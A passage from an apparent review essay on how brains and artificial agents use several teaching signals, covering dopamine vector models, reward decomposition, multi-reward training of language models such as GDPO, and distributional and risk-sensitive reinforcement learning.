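Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. When dopamine lingered much longer than the roughly 20 milliseconds over which the targets changed, learning became worse than with no striatal plasticity. At the reuptake rates that Ejdrup and colleagues use, removing half the dopamine takes more than 20 milliseconds, especially in the lower striatum. Wärnberg and Kumar restored learning by making synapses respond to changes in dopamine rather than its level, but they concede that this exploits the model's perfectly regular decay. Slower movements would also reduce the problem.

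The model also requires the error vector to reach both the dopamine neurons and the output neurons. Wärnberg and Kumar suggest that the motor cortex or the cerebellum could compute it, but they did not model that step. Their mechanism also fails without learning in the connections that leave the striatum, and they acknowledge that direct evidence for such learning is scarce.

To test the theory, they propose using two colours of light to make some dopamine axons in the striatum release more and others less, while keeping total release the same. They predict that this would impair movement learning. However, it could impair learning even if the dopamine signal is normally uniform, because some synapses would receive too much dopamine and others too little. Normal learning would therefore be stronger evidence against a vector than impaired learning would be for one.

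Diffusion might even help where few neurons receive direct feedback. In *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) let an error signal spread locally through simulated networks of this kind, and learning improved on three standard tasks.

### One error for each layer

The signal can be much coarser if each part of the network makes its own prediction. In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) built a network in which every layer estimates the value of each possible action. Each layer calculates its own TD error and learns from it, without receiving errors from the other layers. The network chooses actions using the average of the layers' estimates.

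Each error has a sign and concerns the value of one action, which avoids the ambiguity in the hand example. All the units in a layer share that error, and each adjusts according to its own contribution to the layer's estimate. In the games that Guan and colleagues used, a total of 800 units in three layers learned from only three errors at each step.

The method was tested on 14 tasks: five simplified Atari games, five simulated robot tasks and four classic control problems. Compared with a standard algorithm trained by backpropagation, it performed about equally on one game, slightly better on two and worse on two. On the robot tasks, it performed nearly as well as two strong algorithms but needed somewhat more experience.

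The layers exchange activity but not errors. Each layer passes its activity up immediately and down at the next time step, so lower layers get information about what higher ones have computed. Without the downward links, performance collapsed on two of the games, Seaquest and Asterix. A single layer also failed at both, and making it wider didn't help. So the layers were working together, even though each learned only from its own error.

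Guan and colleagues set out to show that separate errors are enough, not that they are better than one error shared by the whole network. Training every layer on the error in the average estimate would test whether separate errors are better. Guan and colleagues also caution that the nucleus accumbens, the region that inspired the model, has no clear layers.

### Separate compartments in the fruit fly

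The fruit fly's anatomy shows a vector of dopamine signals. The fly learns about smells in a brain region called the mushroom body, where the long fibres of neurons called Kenyon cells carry information about odours through a series of compartments. Each compartment receives dopamine from its own class of neurons and contains the dendrites of particular output neurons, which bias the fly towards certain actions.

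If a Kenyon cell and a compartment's dopamine neuron are active close together in time, the Kenyon cell's synapse onto that compartment's output neuron grows stronger or weaker, depending on which was active first. Whether the output neuron fires doesn't seem to matter. Dopamine can therefore change a smell's effect on one output without changing its effect on the others.

In *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021) asked what signals would be useful in such a circuit. They simulated 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 neurons that carry feedback. They first used an optimisation procedure, standing in for evolution and development, to adjust the connections that control the dopamine neurons. They then fixed those connections and tested the model on new smells, which it could learn about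 only through dopamine-dependent changes at the Kenyon cells' synapses.

The model learned to link smells with reward or punishment. It also learned to weaken a link when the expected outcome did not occur, and to transfer a smell's value to a second smell that predicted the first. Its dopamine neurons developed varied responses, with one broad group responding to reward and another to punishment. The strongest pattern across the whole population still resembled a reward prediction error (RPE), although the procedure did not require one.

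The simplest learning, linking a smell with reward or punishment, needs only two compartments, one for good outcomes and one for bad. Networks with fewer compartments made more errors on the full set of tasks, but Jiang and Litwin-Kumar note that those networks may simply have been harder to optimise.

Varied dopamine responses were more clearly useful when the model's task involved more than reward. When it also had to recognise new smells, many of its dopamine neurons began to respond to novelty. In another version, the model had to track which of three internal states it was in, and its dopamine activity varied with the state. Smells that had preceded a switch to the same state later produced similar patterns in the output neurons. A single number for reward could not have stored which state each smell predicted.

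### What mammals would need

Each model shows that some form of learning is possible under certain conditions:

| Model | Signal | What it learned | What a mammal would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | The same error vector for every unit | To classify images | Separable signals, and neurons or groups with a value for each output |
| Wärnberg and Kumar | A different blend of errors for each striatal neuron | To produce four outputs at once | Dopamine that is fast enough, and learning beyond the striatum |
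| Guan and colleagues | One TD error for each layer | To play games and control simulated robots | Regions that make their own predictions and exchange activity |
| Jiang and Litwin-Kumar | A separate dopamine neuron for each compartment | To predict outcomes from smells | Dopamine neurons with separate territories |

Of the four, the layered model is probably the easiest to reconcile with mammalian anatomy, because it only requires dopamine to differ between regions. Dopamine does differ between the tail of the striatum and the ventral striatum, for example, though the signal in the tail isn't a TD error about reward. The fly's arrangement is harder to apply to mammals, because the territories of dopamine axons in the striatum overlap heavily.

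None of the models shows that a mammal's brain produces the vector it would need. Clark's and Wärnberg's networks calculate their errors from a correct answer that the researchers supply, and the optimisation sets the model fly's dopamine responses. Guan's networks calculate their errors from reward, but they don't show that the brain divides the task in the same way.

A brain-computer interface makes the question easier to test because the experimenter decides how each neuron's activity affects the reward. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, trained mice to control the activity of two intermingled groups of four or five cortical neurons. They tested whether the neurons' dendrites received teaching signals tailored to each cell. A similar experiment in the striatum could measure dopamine beside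 neighbouring cells that the experimenter had given opposite roles. If dopamine after a mistake differed between the cells in a way that matched their roles, it would be carrying a useful vector even at that small scale. If it was the same beside both, the cells would need another source of information to learn their different roles.

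## What changes when an artificial agent's reward is split into parts?

The designer of an artificial agent chooses how many teaching signals it uses, whereas an experimenter has to find out how many a brain uses. Most designers choose just one. Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of TD learning, argued for this in 2004 with the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. If he is right, splitting the reward may help an agent learn, but it can't give the agent a goal that a single reward couldn't express.

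In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a different claim, about abilities rather than goals. They think pursuing a reward in a rich enough environment would produce most or all of what we call intelligence. A squirrel trying to keep its hunger low, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. Silver and colleagues also say a single reward number can represent several objectives, because a designer can combine them in a weighted sum.

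### Can one number express every goal?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that some good compromises are never the best choice under a weighted sum. Suppose an animal can spend its day in one of three places, and a designer gives food the weight w and water the weight 1 − w:

| Place | Food | Water | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 10 | 0 | 10w |
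| River | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Marsh | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any value of w, either the orchard or the river scores at least 5, so the agent never goes to the marsh. But an animal that needs some of both every day should go there.

No weighted sum works in this example, but another single-number reward can. The designer could wait until evening and set the reward to the smaller of the two amounts, which gives 0, 0 and 4. However, the value of a drink would then depend on how much the animal had already eaten, so the reward would depend on the past as well as the present step.

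Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
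- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by that step's discount factor γ.

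The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility, and they already guarantee a single number that may depend on the whole history. The fifth lets the designer ignore everything except the latest step.

Several natural goals break one of these conditions. The animal that needs both food and water breaks the fifth, because after having one, it prefers a future with the other. A designer can fix this by including what the animal has eaten and drunk in the description of each step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that no reward based only on the current situation and action can express certain tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for detecting such tasks.

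A goal that puts safety before speed, however small the gain in safety, breaks continuity. No finite weight on safety is large enough.

Constraints can make an agent's preferences violate the independence axiom. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. Plan A makes 1 delivery with a margin of 0, and plan B makes 3 with a margin of −1. B violates the constraint, so the robot prefers A. Plan C makes no deliveries but has a margin of +1. A coin flip between A and C averages 0.5 deliveries, while one between B and C averages 1.5 deliveries with an average margin of 0, which the constraint allows. The robot therefore prefers the flip between B and C, even though it prefers A to B.

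*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that whether such cases refute Sutton's hypothesis depends on what counts as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to give up goals whose values can't be compared. Bowling and colleagues give justice and mercy as a possible example. Someone who thinks a rational agent must be able to compare such goals won't see giving them up as a loss.

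Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, and that food becomes more valuable as hunger rises. This is weaker evidence against a single reward than it looks, because a single reward function can take hunger as an input.

Their practical arguments are better. An agent with separate objectives can adapt faster when priorities change, and people can inspect and correct its trade-offs. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system keeps its objectives separate, it can detect that it hasn't learned the right trade-off, and then stop or ask someone. But this wouldn't help if the designers had left animal safety out of its objectives.

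### Separate predictions in one agent

Even if a single reward can express the goal, splitting it may make learning easier. Sutton himself, with Joseph Modayil and colleagues, presented one way to do this in 2011. Their system, Horde, learns many general value functions in parallel from a single robot's experience. Each learner has its own signal to predict, discount factor and policy (a rule for choosing actions). One might predict how much light will reach a sensor if the robot keeps turning left. The robot needn't keep turning left for this, because the learner can use whatever fragments of experience match its policy. Horde learned long-term predictions and some goal-directed behaviour on a real robot. However, a prediction about light doesn't determine what the robot should do, and only one policy can control its wheels at a time.

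The Hybrid Reward Architecture, which Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2017, splits the reward into parts, learns a separate value estimate for each, and adds the estimates to choose an action. Each estimate can then be much simpler. If a maze has ten pellets, each either present or eaten, a single table of values needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries for every position of the player. Ten separate tables, one per pellet, need only two entries each per position, or 20 in total. The method scored above human level on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, although its designers had to decide how to divide the reward.

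Multi-objective learning adds the parts of the reward together even later. In the version that Vamplew and colleagues favour, the agent learns a set of policies that covers the trade-offs people might want. A person or a utility function then picks one. If the result is bad, people can choose another without retraining the agent. Successor features and Reward Bases, which appeared earlier as models of dopamine, offer similar flexibility.

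### Two learners at a fork

Adding up separate estimates can go badly wrong. Suppose action A leads to a fork, with food worth 10 on the left and water worth 10 on the right, and the agent can take only one. Action B yields food worth 6 and water worth 6. If each learner assumes that the agent will do what is best for that learner's own reward, the estimates are:

| | Food estimate | Water estimate | Sum | True worth |
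|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Action B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The food learner assumes a left turn and the water learner assumes a right turn. The agent chooses A and gets 10 when it could have had 12. More experience doesn't help, because each estimate is correct for an agent that pursues only that one reward.

The error comes from the learning rule. Let Qᵢ be learner i's estimate of the value of an action in a given situation. In Q-learning, the learner moves its estimate towards

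rᵢ + γ × (the highest Qᵢ among the next actions)

Each learner takes the maximum of its own estimates over next actions. The sum of these maxima is never lower than the maximum of the summed estimates, so the combined estimate can be too high but not too low. It is correct when the same next action has the highest value for every learner. The basic form of the Hybrid Reward Architecture trains its estimates this way, so it can also overestimate.

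Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already described a repair. A central arbitrator adds up the learners' estimates and picks the action with the highest total. Each learner then uses a rule called Sarsa, which moves its estimate towards

rᵢ + γ × (Qᵢ for the action the agent actually takes next)

If the agent turns left at the fork, the food learner values A at 10 and the water learner values it at 0. The total is 10, so the agent correctly prefers B. Russell and Zimdars report that this arrangement gives the best policy for the agent as a whole, while separate Q-learning does not. The arrangement works because adding the Sarsa updates gives the same result as running Sarsa on the total reward. The dopamine models with separate components mostly avoid the mistake for a similar reason, since each component compares its prediction with what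 follows the animal's actual choice.

But this repair makes the agent somewhat less flexible. Suppose the agent has always been hungry and has always turned left, and then becomes so thirsty that only water matters. Its stored water values are 0 for A and 6 for B, so it picks B, although A followed by a right turn would give it 10. The greedy water learner would have picked A. Greedy estimates assume that later choices will maximize the reward being estimated, so they suit an agent that may soon care about only one reward, while Sarsa's estimates suit an agent whose priorities stay the same.

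### Several rewards for a language model

Developers now often train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and GRPO adds up each response's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

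Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed that this throws information away. Their alternative, released in January, normalises each reward separately and adds the results afterwards. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, the first response gets these advantages:

| First response | Second response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | Fails both | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Passes one | Fails both | +0.71 | +0.71 |
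| Correct, wrong format | Incorrect, right format | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the totals are 2 and 0. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so the better response's advantage is 1/1.41 = 0.71. In the second row, the totals are 1 and 0, and the advantage is 0.5/0.71 = 0.71. GRPO therefore makes the same update whether the better response wins on one reward or on both. GDPO gives 0.71 for each reward won, so winning on both doubles the advantage. It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, which preserves this two-to-one ratio.

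In the last row, the two responses have opposite strengths. Under GDPO, the parts of each response's reward still cancel, so the model learns nothing from either one.

The practical benefits are mostly modest. On a test of using software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the right format 81% and 76% of the time, respectively. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate the first two rows of the table, but a model trained that way never produced the right format.

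Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes. On AIME, a difficult competition, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before | With GRPO | With GDPO | Too long before | With GRPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
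| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter but less accurate, and GDPO reduced accuracy less than GRPO did. On some easier tests, though, the two larger models were slightly more accurate with GRPO.

Adjusting the reward weights was a poor way to set priorities. Brevity is easier to learn than correct maths, and halving its weight barely changed how often the 7B model's answers exceeded the length limit. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised the model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of its answers were now too long. The rule multiplies the two rewards, which makes the reward for brevity depend on correctness in a way that a weighted sum can't, but the result is still a single number.

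Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extended GDPO to continuous rewards for training models that describe images. If one description scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for coverage and another scores the reverse, GRPO treats them the same because both total 1.2. GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group of responses, which gives more influence to rewards that vary less. It therefore distinguishes the two descriptions if accuracy and coverage vary by different amounts. For any one group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, and the spread of each reward's scores determines its weight.

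### Sending each reward to its own words

GDPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model calls the right tool but leaves out a required tag, training penalises the correct tool call along with everything else. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) directs each reward mainly to the tokens it depends on.

To find those tokens, they feed the finished response back through the model twice. The prompt in one pass includes the information used to check every reward, such as the required format, a reference answer or an error message, while the prompt in the other omits the information for one reward. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the passes are the most relevant to that reward. In one response, a database query referred to a table called "telefone" that did not exist. Removing the error message changed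 the predictions mostly at that word, so that word received most of the penalty.

Half of each advantage goes to tokens in proportion to their relevance, and the other half is spread evenly. A token with four times the average relevance gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 times the usual advantage, while an irrelevant token gets half the usual advantage.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at writing database queries averaged 70.9% with GRPO, 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with the new method. When the researchers shuffled the relevance weights within each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%, which shows that accuracy depends on which tokens receive the advantage. When all the rewards shared one set of relevance weights, accuracy was still 72.6%. About 60% of the gain over GDPO came from finding important tokens, and the rest came from giving each reward its own set of weights.

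The method helped most when there were many rewards. After training with five to thirteen rewards per prompt, it beat GDPO on a test of following unfamiliar instructions, by 2.4 points with one model and 3.2 with another. In tool-use training, which had only two rewards, it mainly sped up learning. After ten training steps, a small model produced the right format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO. Zhai and colleagues report that each training step takes 10 to 20% longer. The method also can't localise a reward for brevity, since no particular word makes a response too long.

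### Mixing policies

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (July 2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues object that GDPO still combines the rewards before it updates the model, so conflicting rewards compete within each update. They propose training one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns what responses that fail on any reward look like. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy the model follows.

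To write the next token, the system combines the policies' scores for each candidate:

score = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋

Here z₁ and z₂ are the scores from the reward policies, z₋ is the score from the negative policy, and the α's set the priorities. γ is the weight on the negative policy, not a discount factor. Users can change the priorities without retraining.

Liang and colleagues tested their method on science questions, using an overall score that averages format and accuracy. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, their method scored 62.7 and GDPO scored 45.0. Most of that gap came from format. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of answers had the right format with their method and 26% with GDPO, while accuracy was 33% and 28%. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, their method scored 69.3, GRPO 68.7 and GDPO 68.0, so GDPO doesn't always beat a plain sum of rewards.

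The reported 8-point lead with a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, seems to come from an arithmetic error. Its three scores on the harder test average 47.6, but the published table lists the average as 58.5. With the corrected figure, the lead would be about 2.6 points.

Mixing policies could also recreate the fork. Suppose an opening sentence can lead to an answer that is excellent on safety or on helpfulness, but not on both. Policies trained entirely separately might each favour that opening. Liang and colleagues train every policy on responses generated by the mixture, so each policy learns from how the whole system continues a response. This should limit the problem, much as Sarsa does.

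### Where the single number returns

Every one of these designs brings the parts together somewhere:

| Design | What stays separate | Where the parts meet |
|---|---|---|
| Horde | Predictions of many signals | Choice: one policy controls the robot at a time |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | A value estimate for each reward | Choice: the agent adds the estimates |
| Russell and Zimdars | A value estimate for each reward | Choice: the arbitrator adds the estimates |
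| Multi-objective learning | Rewards and often whole policies | Choice: a person or utility function ranks the policies |
| GDPO | The normalisation of each reward | Update: one number for each response |
| Zhai and colleagues | How each reward is spread over the tokens | Update: one number for each token |
| Liang and colleagues | A policy for each reward | Choice: a weighted sum of scores for each token |

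The common-currency argument of Montague and Berns applies again to choices, because an agent has to rank its options. A rule such as "safety first, then speed" ranks options without adding anything up, but if the list of options is finite, even that ranking can be written as one number per option.

An agent can learn without combining its rewards into a single value, but separate updates to a single policy may have no advantage over a combined one. If two advantages act on the same tokens of the same response, applying one after the other has almost exactly the same effect on the model as applying their sum. Splitting the reward makes a difference when the parts go to different places, as in Zhai and Liang's work, but not when dopamine errors mix completely on their way to the striatum.

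## Does learning the whole distribution change how an agent treats risk?

An agent with a single reward can still have many prediction errors if it learns the whole distribution of rewards. The optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons described earlier may help the brain do this. Engineers have also built artificial agents that learn distributions, and they can use these agents to test whether such learning changes an agent's choices.

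### How an agent stores a distribution

The return is the discounted total of future reward, and value is its average. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, kept the whole distribution of the return instead. Let Z(x, a) be the return after action a in situation x. It varies by chance, and it follows the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R(x, a) + γZ(X′, A′)

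R is the reward, X′ and A′ are the next situation and action, and =ᴰ means the two sides have the same distribution. In words, the agent takes the distribution of returns from the next step, shrinks it towards 0 by the discount factor γ and shifts it by the reward.

C51, the algorithm that came out of this work, divides the range of possible returns into 51 evenly spaced bins and learns a probability for each. Suppose there are only 11 bins, at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the next step offers a return of 0 or 10 with equal odds. If γ is 0.9 and the reward is 0.5, those two outcomes move to 0.5 and 9.5, where there are no bins. The algorithm therefore splits each probability between the two nearest bins, which puts 25% at each of 0, 1, 9 and 10. It then moves its prediction towards this target. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement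 Learning* (2023) notes that C51 usually needs many bins, and that a designer often has to reset their range for a task with larger or smaller rewards.

QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), fixes the probabilities and learns the returns that go with them, so it doesn't need a preset range of returns. With four outputs, it learns the quantiles at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. For a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, these are 0, 0, 10 and 10. It learns each quantile by weighting underestimates and overestimates unequally, like the quantile learners described earlier.

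The third method, IQN, takes the quantile level as an input. The network trains on randomly drawn levels and can output the quantile at any level, as *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains.

### One distribution, several attitudes

Suppose an agent can have a certain 4 or an even chance of 0 or 10, and has learned both distributions perfectly. Its choice still depends on how it turns each distribution into a number:

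| What the agent acts on | Certain 4 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 5 | Gamble |
| Average of the worst half | 4 | 0 | Certain 4 |
| Average of the worst 90% | 4 | 4.4 | Gamble |
| Average of the best half | 4 | 10 | Gamble |

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, CVaR is the mean of all outcomes, and a smaller α makes the agent more cautious. In this example, the agent's choice switches at α = 0.83. The agent in the last row is a true risk-seeker, since it would gamble even if the larger prize were only 5.

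The distribution therefore doesn't determine the agent's attitude to risk. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise treats converting the distribution into a single number as a separate step. In IQN, the designer can change the attitude to risk without retraining the predictions, just by changing which levels the agent samples. Drawing them from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1 turns the agent in the first row into the one in the second. When the network predicts costs, the bad outcomes are at the upper levels, so *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples only those.

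An agent can also be cautious without learning a distribution. If the designer replaces each reward with its square root, the certain 4 becomes 2 and the gamble averages 1.58, so an agent that learns only averages refuses the gamble. But the caution is then built into the averages, and the agent has to relearn them to change how it treats risk.

Lowet's experiment may show the same separation in animals, since the mice licked equally for the certain drop and the gamble even though their striatal neurons responded differently to the two.

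These distributions leave out the risk that comes from the agent's own ignorance. Bellemare and colleagues stress that Z describes only chance in the world. An agent that has received a reward of 4 from an action three times may predict 4 with certainty, and choosing cautiously based on that prediction won't protect it if the fourth result is a disaster.

### Better learning without any caution

C51 and QR-DQN normally choose actions by their mean return, so they are no more risk-averse than an ordinary agent. They still often learn better. On Atari games, C51 clearly outperformed DQN, a standard deep-learning agent that learns only means. *QUOTA* (2018) describes further gains from QR-DQN and then IQN.

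This is puzzling because the extra information seems to go unused. In the example with 11 bins, the target distribution has a mean of 5, which is the same as the target in ordinary learning (0.5 + 0.9 × 5). Lyle and colleagues, in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proved that the two approaches behave identically in many cases where the agent keeps a table of values or uses a simple linear formula. Where they differed, the distributional version sometimes did worse. The benefit must therefore come largely from how distributions interact with deep networks. Predicting many parts of a distribution may force the network to develop more useful internal features. A distribution may also be a steadier target than a single number.

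The benefit might also come from how errors are scored. C51 treats prediction as classification, assigning probabilities to bins, while DQN predicts a number directly. *Stop Regressing* (2024) separates classification from learning the distribution of returns by spreading an ordinary estimate of the mean over neighbouring bins. If a network trained this way does as well as C51, learning the distribution isn't what helps. However, *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concludes that a better-behaved loss function can't fully explain C51's performance.

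An agent can also get such gains without learning a distribution. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) describes one such agent, a variant of DQN that beat C51 by adding to the reward a term based on the probability of the chosen action. Adding the same term to IQN set a new record on the Atari benchmark, so the two improvements seem to be at least partly separate.

Later theory gives a more specific reason to expect faster learning. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the total reward its distributional learner loses compared with the best policy. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square root of the number of training rounds K, but when returns vary little, it grows only with the logarithm of K. For 10,000 rounds, these are 100 and about 9, ignoring constants. Squared error, the usual way to learn a mean, implicitly assumes equal noise everywhere, so it can't benefit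 as much when the outcome is nearly certain. The proof assumes that actions have predictable effects, which is true when a language model adds a word to its text but not when a robot walks on ice.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on maths problems. The distributional version solved 82.3% of problems in an easy set and 67.4% in a harder one, compared with 81.4% and 65.4% for the version trained with squared error. But each answer was either right or wrong, so the chance of success determines the entire distribution and the distributional version had nothing more to store. Its small advantage presumably came from how it scored errors.

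### When the distribution won't settle

For a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the distributional equation brings any starting guess to the correct distribution. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proves convergence for learning from samples with fixed bins. An agent that is still improving its policy can be less stable. Suppose one action gives a certain 5 and another gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The means are equal, so tiny errors decide which action looks better, and the predicted distribution for the step before can jump back and forth between the two actions' distributions. This doesn't affect an agent that acts on the mean, which stays at 5, but if an agent acts on the average of the worst half of outcomes, its estimate would jump between 5 and 0.

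### Cautious at each step, but not overall

A designer who wants a cautious agent might have it choose, at every step, the action with the best CVaR from there on. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that this common method can fail. In a version of their counterexample with larger rewards, the agent starts with a coin flip. If it comes up heads, the episode ends with a reward of 10. If it comes up tails, the agent must choose between a certain 0.1 and a second flip, again for 10 or nothing. The designer cares about the worst 40% of outcomes.

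| Choice after tails | Outcomes of the whole episode | Worst 40%, judged after tails | Worst 40%, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0.1 | 10 or 0.1, equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flip again | 10 in 75% of episodes, 0 in 25% | 0 | 3.75 |

After tails, the second flip fails half the time, so the worst 40% of outcomes from that point are all failures. Counted from the start, only a quarter of all episodes end with nothing, so the worst 40% includes some that end with 10. The agent that is careful at each step takes the 0.1 and does far worse by the designer's measure.

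Judging the total from the start gives what Lim and Malik call static CVaR. Dynamic CVaR works backwards, replacing each later step with its own worst-case average before judging the earlier one. The common method can miss dynamic CVaR too. Suppose an agent can either take 0.1 before the first flip or decline it and flip, where heads guarantees 10 and tails leads to a second flip. Under dynamic CVaR, the second flip is worth 0, which makes the whole sequence worth 0, so the agent should take the 0.1. But a distributional agent using the common method has learned that the sequence fails only 25% of the time, so it values the sequence at 3.75 and flips.

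Each measure has an advantage. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that dynamic measures are time-consistent, so the agent never has a reason to abandon its earlier plan, while static ones are often easier to interpret. An agent with a static goal would plan to flip again after tails, but if it applied the same goal afresh once tails came up, it would want to take the 0.1 instead.

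Lim and Malik's solution is to have the agent track its progress toward a threshold set at the start. The threshold is the top of its worst 40% of returns, which is 10 under the better plan. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward received from the threshold and adjusts for discounting, then chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. After tails, the threshold is still 10. A certain 0.1 would fall short by 9.9 and the second flip by 5 on average, so the agent flips. If it had already collected enough to pass its threshold, it could take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

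They tested this on deciding when to exercise stock options, using ten large American companies. The agents trained on simulated prices based on data from 2005 to 2015, and the threshold method gave better worst-case results than the stepwise method on real prices from 2016 to 2019. In the Atari game Asterix, the stepwise method did worse than an agent with no aversion to risk, even when each was scored on the average of its worst quarter of games. The Asterix result comes from only three training runs.

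Lim and Malik did not prove that their method always converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises this gap and the method's restriction to CVaR. It reports better results with an alternative that has a convergence proof and handles other risk measures.

The distinction may also matter for understanding people. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, applied CVaR to human choices in the two-step task and found substantial risk aversion that had been hidden by a tendency to repeat earlier choices. They then considered time-consistent alternatives.

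### Language models and the chance they control

The coin in these examples is outside the agent's control, but a language model generates its own randomness when it picks each word. Zhou and colleagues give an example where this matters. One opening leads to a certain reward of 0.1. After the other, the original model finds a reward of 1 only 5% of the time, for an average of 0.05. Their system guides the model by converting the distribution of its rewards into

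η × ln(E[exp(Z/η)])

where a small η gives the best outcomes more weight. At an η of 0.1, the first opening scores 0.1 and the second 0.70. Choosing the second looks reckless, but the 5% is not luck. The same guidance applies to the next choice and makes the model take the rewarding path 99.9% of the time. Since the learned distribution doesn't depend on η, one network can serve many settings.

Other recent methods build the attitude to risk into training. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on bundles of five maths questions. Their objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of bundle scores and ignores differences among the best 20%. The model averaged 46.65% on six hard tests, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO. About 60% of the lead over DAPO comes from only three more correct answers across two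 AIME competitions with 30 problems each.

Bundling also seems essential. The answer to a single question is either right or wrong, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from, whereas the score on a bundle of questions can still vary. On two easier tests, the method averaged 68.25% with bundles and 65.80% without them, which was below GRPO's 66.55%. Ren and colleagues didn't report a version that bundles questions but trains on the mean, so it is unclear how much risk aversion contributes. They did try a risk-seeking version, which improved faster for the first 50 steps but then stalled at about 54% on one of the easier tests, while the risk-averse version reached 56%.

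*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. A risk-seeking objective made models much more likely to solve a maths problem at least once in several attempts, without reducing their accuracy on a single attempt. The two results may be compatible if "risk" refers to different distributions. Caution across questions focuses training on the hard ones, which make up the bad tail, while risk-seeking across several attempts at one hard question reinforces the rare success in the good tail. Training the same model with each kind of objective, using the same bundles, would show whether this explains the disagreement.

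*DVPO* (2025) learns a distribution of values for each token, narrowing the lower tail to reduce the effect of misleading feedback and widening the upper tail to preserve variety. It reports better results than GRPO and the older standard algorithm PPO on dialogue, maths and science questions with noisy feedback.

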